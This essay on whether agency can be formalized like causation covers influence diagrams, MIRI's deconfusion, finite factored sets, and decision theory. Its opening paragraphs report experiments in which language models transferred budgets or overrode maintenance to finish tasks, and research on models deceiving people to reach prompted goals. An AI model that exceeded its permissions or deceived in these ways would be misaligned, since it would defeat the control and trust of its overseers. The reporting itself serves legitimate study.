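A diagram predicts what an optimal agent would do, so researchers have to test whether a real system responds to the incentive. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested ten language models for behaviour such as transferring budgets or overriding maintenance in order to complete a task. The models did this in 86 of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. One comparison used two versions of a task whose instructions permitted the behaviour, but it helped complete the task in only one of them. The models did it 7.6 percentage points less often in the other version, which is evidence that they acted partly because of what the behaviour would achieve. The comparison resembles the second condition in Kenton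 and colleagues' test, which cuts a decision off from its effects to see whether the system stops adapting.

An incentive that a designer has in mind may not influence the system. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models changed their behaviour when the incentive was part of the structure of a bargaining or committee task, but not when the prompt merely stated it. For an inbox-sorting task, the researchers correctly predicted in advance that the incentive would have no effect. Someone who drew a utility node because the prompt mentioned a score could therefore get the diagram wrong. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly notes that although the 2021 tests reveal the incentives in a given graph, an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

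An experiment may show that a system pursues a goal without showing that the goal is its own. Researchers often study deception by giving a language model a goal in its instructions and observing whether it deceives people to achieve it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and argues that no existing experiment on deception has established this, because the results can always be explained by an objective that came entirely from outside the model. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects, wherever its objective came from. A model that lies only to achieve a goal in its prompt could therefore be an agent by their definition without having been shown to be one by the 2026 paper's. Their definition is more useful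 for predicting when the model will lie, but it can't be used to determine whether the model would still lie if nobody had given it the goal.

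## Whether causation is a good precedent for formalizing agency

Influence diagrams use the mathematics of causation to describe agents. The history of causation also gives a reason for optimism about formalizing agency. Russell called the law of causality a relic in 1912, and by the end of the century people could calculate with causes. "Agent", "goal" and "optimization" are about as vague now as "cause" was then, so perhaps somebody will define them exactly too.

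### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, calls this kind of progress *deconfusion*. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, in 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞. Students today can avoid this confusion because Georg Cantor and others found better concepts, which people can learn without Cantor's talent. Similarly, Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines of mathematics.

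MIRI wanted the same for optimization and for "aiming" an AI system at a task. A program that plays Go seems safe partly because it reasons only about a Go board, not the real world, but MIRI could not say exactly how reasoning about the two differs. A hunter-gatherer who thinks that spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the real world, even though many of his beliefs are false.

Confounding is an example of what deconfusion can achieve. In 1994, Julious and Mullee's definition of confounding still counted infections caused by an operation as confounders. A student who knows the back-door criterion can avoid that mistake.

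### Definitions that survive pressure

John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that rough definitions may not be good enough. He starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In his story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded weight instead, it produced heavy lumps of steel. Likewise, an AI system trained to produce results that people rate highly might produce ones that only look good.

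Wentworth calls a mathematical definition that holds up under such pressure a "true name". His example is a device that must not leak secrets by radio. Its radio signal can have zero correlation with the signals inside and still leak information about them. Suppose that an internal signal S is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and that the radio signal is S². Their correlation is zero, but anyone who receives a 0 knows that S is 0. Requiring zero *mutual information* is stricter, because the signals must then be statistically independent, so no analysis of the radio signal alone can reveal anything about S.

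Even this definition can miss a leak. Suppose independent tosses of a fair coin determine the secret and the device's power use, and the radio signal shows whether they match. The radio signal is independent of the secret, but an eavesdropper who also reads the electricity meter can work out the secret. The designers still have to think of everything the eavesdropper might observe, just as someone drawing a causal graph has to think of every confounder.

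The effect of an intervention is a good candidate for a true name. Barometer readings predict storms well until someone who wants fine weather starts holding the needle up. The probability P(storm | do(needle up)) remains correct even then.

### Time order without given variables

In a talk published as MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant called Pearl's approach the "best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein". He meant the methods that infer causal arrows from independences between variables, since an arrow from X to Y means that X comes before Y. But he also thought Pearl was "kind of cheating", because these methods start with a given set of variables, and choosing the variables is a large part of the work.

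Garrabrant begins with a set of possible outcomes and treats every question about them as a variable. Suppose the outcomes are pairs of bits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. X is the first bit, Y is the second, and Z is whether they match. Nothing makes X and Y more basic than Z, because any two of the three determine the third. Garrabrant calls a set of questions a *factorization* if every combination of answers picks out exactly one outcome. X and Y form a factorization, and so do X and Z. The questions in a factorization are its factors, and the *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is only part of the other's.

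Here are some invented frequencies:

| X | Y | Do they match? | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 72% |
| 0 | 0 | yes | 18% |
| 1 | 0 | no | 8% |
| 0 | 1 | no | 2% |

X is 1 in 80% of the cases where the bits match and in 80% of those where they don't, so X is independent of Z. Pearl's methods could not direct an arrow between X and Y from these data. Garrabrant infers that X comes before Y:

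1. X and Z are independent, so their histories have no factor in common.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so each factor in X's history is also in Y's or Z's. None is in Z's, so all of them are in Y's.
3. X and Y together determine Z. If Y's history were the same as X's, Z's history would lie inside X's, and by step 1 it would have to be empty.
4. A variable with an empty history never varies, but Z does. Y's history therefore contains something more than X's.

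The conclusion is that X and Z are basic and that Y results from them. Garrabrant hopes that such reasoning can also identify natural concepts, for example by showing that "blue" is more basic than an artificial property that combines an object's colour with an unrelated bit.

Like faithfulness, step 1 assumes that an independence in the data is not a coincidence. A process that chose Y first and then X, with suitable probabilities, could produce the same table. Such coincidences occur even in simple cases. If X were a fair coin and the bits still matched 90% of the time, Y would also be independent of Z. The same argument would then put Y before X, so no factored set could fit the data.

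Factored sets have a clearer advantage when some variables determine others. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) point out that the energies of a gas's particles determine its temperature. Suppose a thermometer shows the temperature with some error. Its reading is independent of the energies given the temperature, and also independent of the temperature given the energies, because the energies fix the temperature. No causal graph implies exactly these independences. Garrabrant and colleagues define a replacement for d-separation that handles such cases and prove that it holds exactly when two variables are independent in every distribution that fits the factored space.

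A brain state determines a decision in the same way that the energies determine the temperature, so a theory of agents may need something like this. But MIRI's transcript lists applications to agents that are part of their environment as future work.

### Doubts about the precedent

The AI researcher Richard Ngo once compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation, but biologists cannot do this for fitness because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, and he called the opposite view "realism about rationality". He has since come to accept something close to the view he criticized.

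His comparison is also less discouraging than it seems. Biologists can't calculate fitness from an organism's traits, but they have exact equations for how fitness differences change a gene's frequency. Pearl's formalism likewise lets researchers calculate what follows from a set of causal arrows, but it doesn't determine which arrows are correct. A mathematics of agency could take goals as given, as influence diagrams already do.

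The post *We are confused about agency* disputes the slogan in its title and compares agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, but work by many different mechanisms. The post argues that economics, statistics and decision theory probably already contain most of the concepts needed to understand agency. One commenter replied that expected utility theory has anomalies, as physics did before Einstein, and that these point to a better theory. The post's author answered that expected utility theory works well for ideal agents, and saw no reason to expect an elegant theory for agents with limited time and memory.

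The history of formalizing causation gives both sides some support. In 1920 statisticians had probability, correlation and regression but still lacked a basic concept. But the mathematics developed later covers the effects of interventions much better than it covers actual causation.

Causation is also a precedent that people chose because its formalization succeeded. A commenter on *Agent foundations*, a post by the researcher Alex Altair, objects to a similar comparison with computation. The commenter suspects that computation is unusual in having such a neat theory, and that people remember the few concepts that have one and forget the rest.

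In a comment on *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, who helped prove the impossibility result about interpreting interventions, says Pearl's framework will probably not be a good mathematics for agency. One of his main reasons is that it is unclear what it means to intervene on a variable that is an abstraction. He adds that other theories of counterfactuals have the same problem, because "if X were the case" describes many possible worlds and nobody has a principled way to weigh them. An agent faces this problem whenever it considers an action it could carry out in several ways.

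### An agent inside its own model

A doctor who uses the kidney-stone graph can treat her choice of operation as an intervention because nothing in the graph determines what she will do. An agent that models the whole world, including itself, can't treat its choices this way, because its model includes whatever determines them. Pearl granted that causality disappears from a model of the entire universe.

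Newcomb's problem shows what can go wrong. A predictor offers a program two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor, having read the program's code, expected it to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. An intervention on the program's action removes the arrows into that action and leaves the prediction alone. If p is the probability that the million is there, the expected winnings are

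one box: p × $1,000,000,
both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes looks better whatever p is. But if the predictor is always right, programs that reason this way get $1,000, and programs that take one box get $1 million.

The program could instead intervene elsewhere in the graph. *Decision theory*, a post about Pearl's graphs, describes at least three options, including the agent's physical "innards" and the output of its algorithm. If the predictor scanned the innards, intervening on them also changes the prediction, so the program takes one box.

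Innards are not enough when two separately built machines run the same program in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Altering one machine does nothing to the other. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, therefore adds the computation itself to the graph:

first machine's move ← output of the computation → second machine's move.

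Setting the output changes both moves, so the program compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that the agent recalculates only what follows from the output and draws no new conclusions about what led to it. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, as Fisher suggested, such an agent would not give up smoking to avoid having the gene.

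*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the connection between the two machines *subjunctive dependence* and treats causal dependence as a special case of it. The difficulty is that a program's output on a given input is a matter of logic. If the program cooperates, supposing that it defects is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 instead of 7336. In ordinary logic, anything follows from this. Subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by $1 million gives $0 = $1 million. The program could use such reasoning to prove that defecting would win it any prize.

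An intervention in an SCM avoids contradictions by replacing one equation and keeping the others. For computations, nobody knows which others to keep. Suppose the predictor uses a rough imitation of the program. An SCM does not determine whether the imitation would also give a different answer if the program did, because its users have to supply the arrows. They can get the arrows for a drug from experiments, but no experiment can make a computation return something other than its actual result, which is a mathematical fact and cannot change. This makes computations harder to model than Cartwright's carburettor, whose parts could change, but not separately.

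Another MIRI theory, logical induction, assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI regards it as a clue to how people use "probably" in mathematics. In Pearl's terms, logical induction is closer to seeing than to doing. Learning that one program cooperates can be evidence that a similar one does, but that evidence does not determine what would happen if the first one defected.

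### The four tests applied to agency

Formal accounts of agency can express some of what they need to. Influence diagrams let us distinguish a system that has an incentive to change users' opinions from one that changes them only as a side effect. But there is still no accepted way to express what would follow if a program gave a different answer from the one it actually gives, or what it takes for a system to reason about the real world.

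Once somebody has drawn the diagram, researchers can derive answers by rule, as they do with the graphical criteria for incentives and the calculation in timeless decision theory. Drawing the diagram is harder. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* objects that even the procedure for discovering agents starts with variables that divide neatly into decisions, utilities and chance. Researchers may instead have a record of every calculation in a training run.

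Independent attempts to define agency do not yet agree. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* and its accompanying discussion compare several similar theorems. Coherence theorems show that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if it were maximizing a utility function. Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that a sufficiently robust agent behaves as if it had a causal model. These theorems describe different aspects of an agent, so they can't confirm each other as Church's and Turing's definitions of computability did. They also leave open whether anything inside the agent represents the utility function or uses the model.

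Where definitions of agency do compete, they conflict. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes an existing thermostat, but MacDermott and colleagues' measure could count it as highly goal-directed, since its behavior can be predicted from the goal of keeping a steady temperature. Decision theories also give different answers to Newcomb's problem, and in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a decision theorist who refereed a paper on the theory says he thinks its account is wrong. By contrast, followers of Pearl and followers of Rubin argue about notation but get the same causal effect from the same assumptions.

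### A substitute for the randomized trial

The remaining test is experiment, which Altair argues in *Agent foundations* is hardly relevant to the field. Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without experiments. The powerful agents Altair is concerned about do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and he thinks existing AI models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. The critic replies that humans and current AI models can both be tested, and that if a theory can't be applied to either, there is little reason to trust it about future systems.

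The critic has the better argument, especially now that AI systems carry out long tasks as agents. The comparison with Turing is also weak, because definitions of agency lack the agreement that supported his. Wentworth asks for more than Altair does. He wants both mathematical proof and empirical evidence that systems that satisfy a definition have the other properties people expect.

The nearest equivalent of a randomized trial for agency is to randomly vary what a system's actions achieve and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers already do something similar when they compare a language model's behaviour on two versions of a task, where misbehaviour helps in only one. Any theory of agency has to accommodate the difference in behaviour, however it defines an agent. But such experiments do not show whether a goal is the system's own, or what the system would do with abilities it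 does not yet have.

They would not resolve the dispute about logical counterfactuals either. Someone could run programs against a predictor that reads their code, and those that take one box would win more. People who favour taking both boxes already accept this, but they reply that the predictor rewards irrational programs. As with Suzy and Billy's stones, the two sides agree about what would happen but disagree about how to describe it.

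Researchers could test causal claims by experiment some seventy years before Pearl published the do-calculus, so they could compare his formulas with results that did not depend on them. Faraday's experiments likewise came before Maxwell's equations. In 2018 MIRI acknowledged that people had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Researchers have since begun to use experiments on incentives to test theories of how agents respond to consequences, but they still have no such test for theories of logical counterfactuals.
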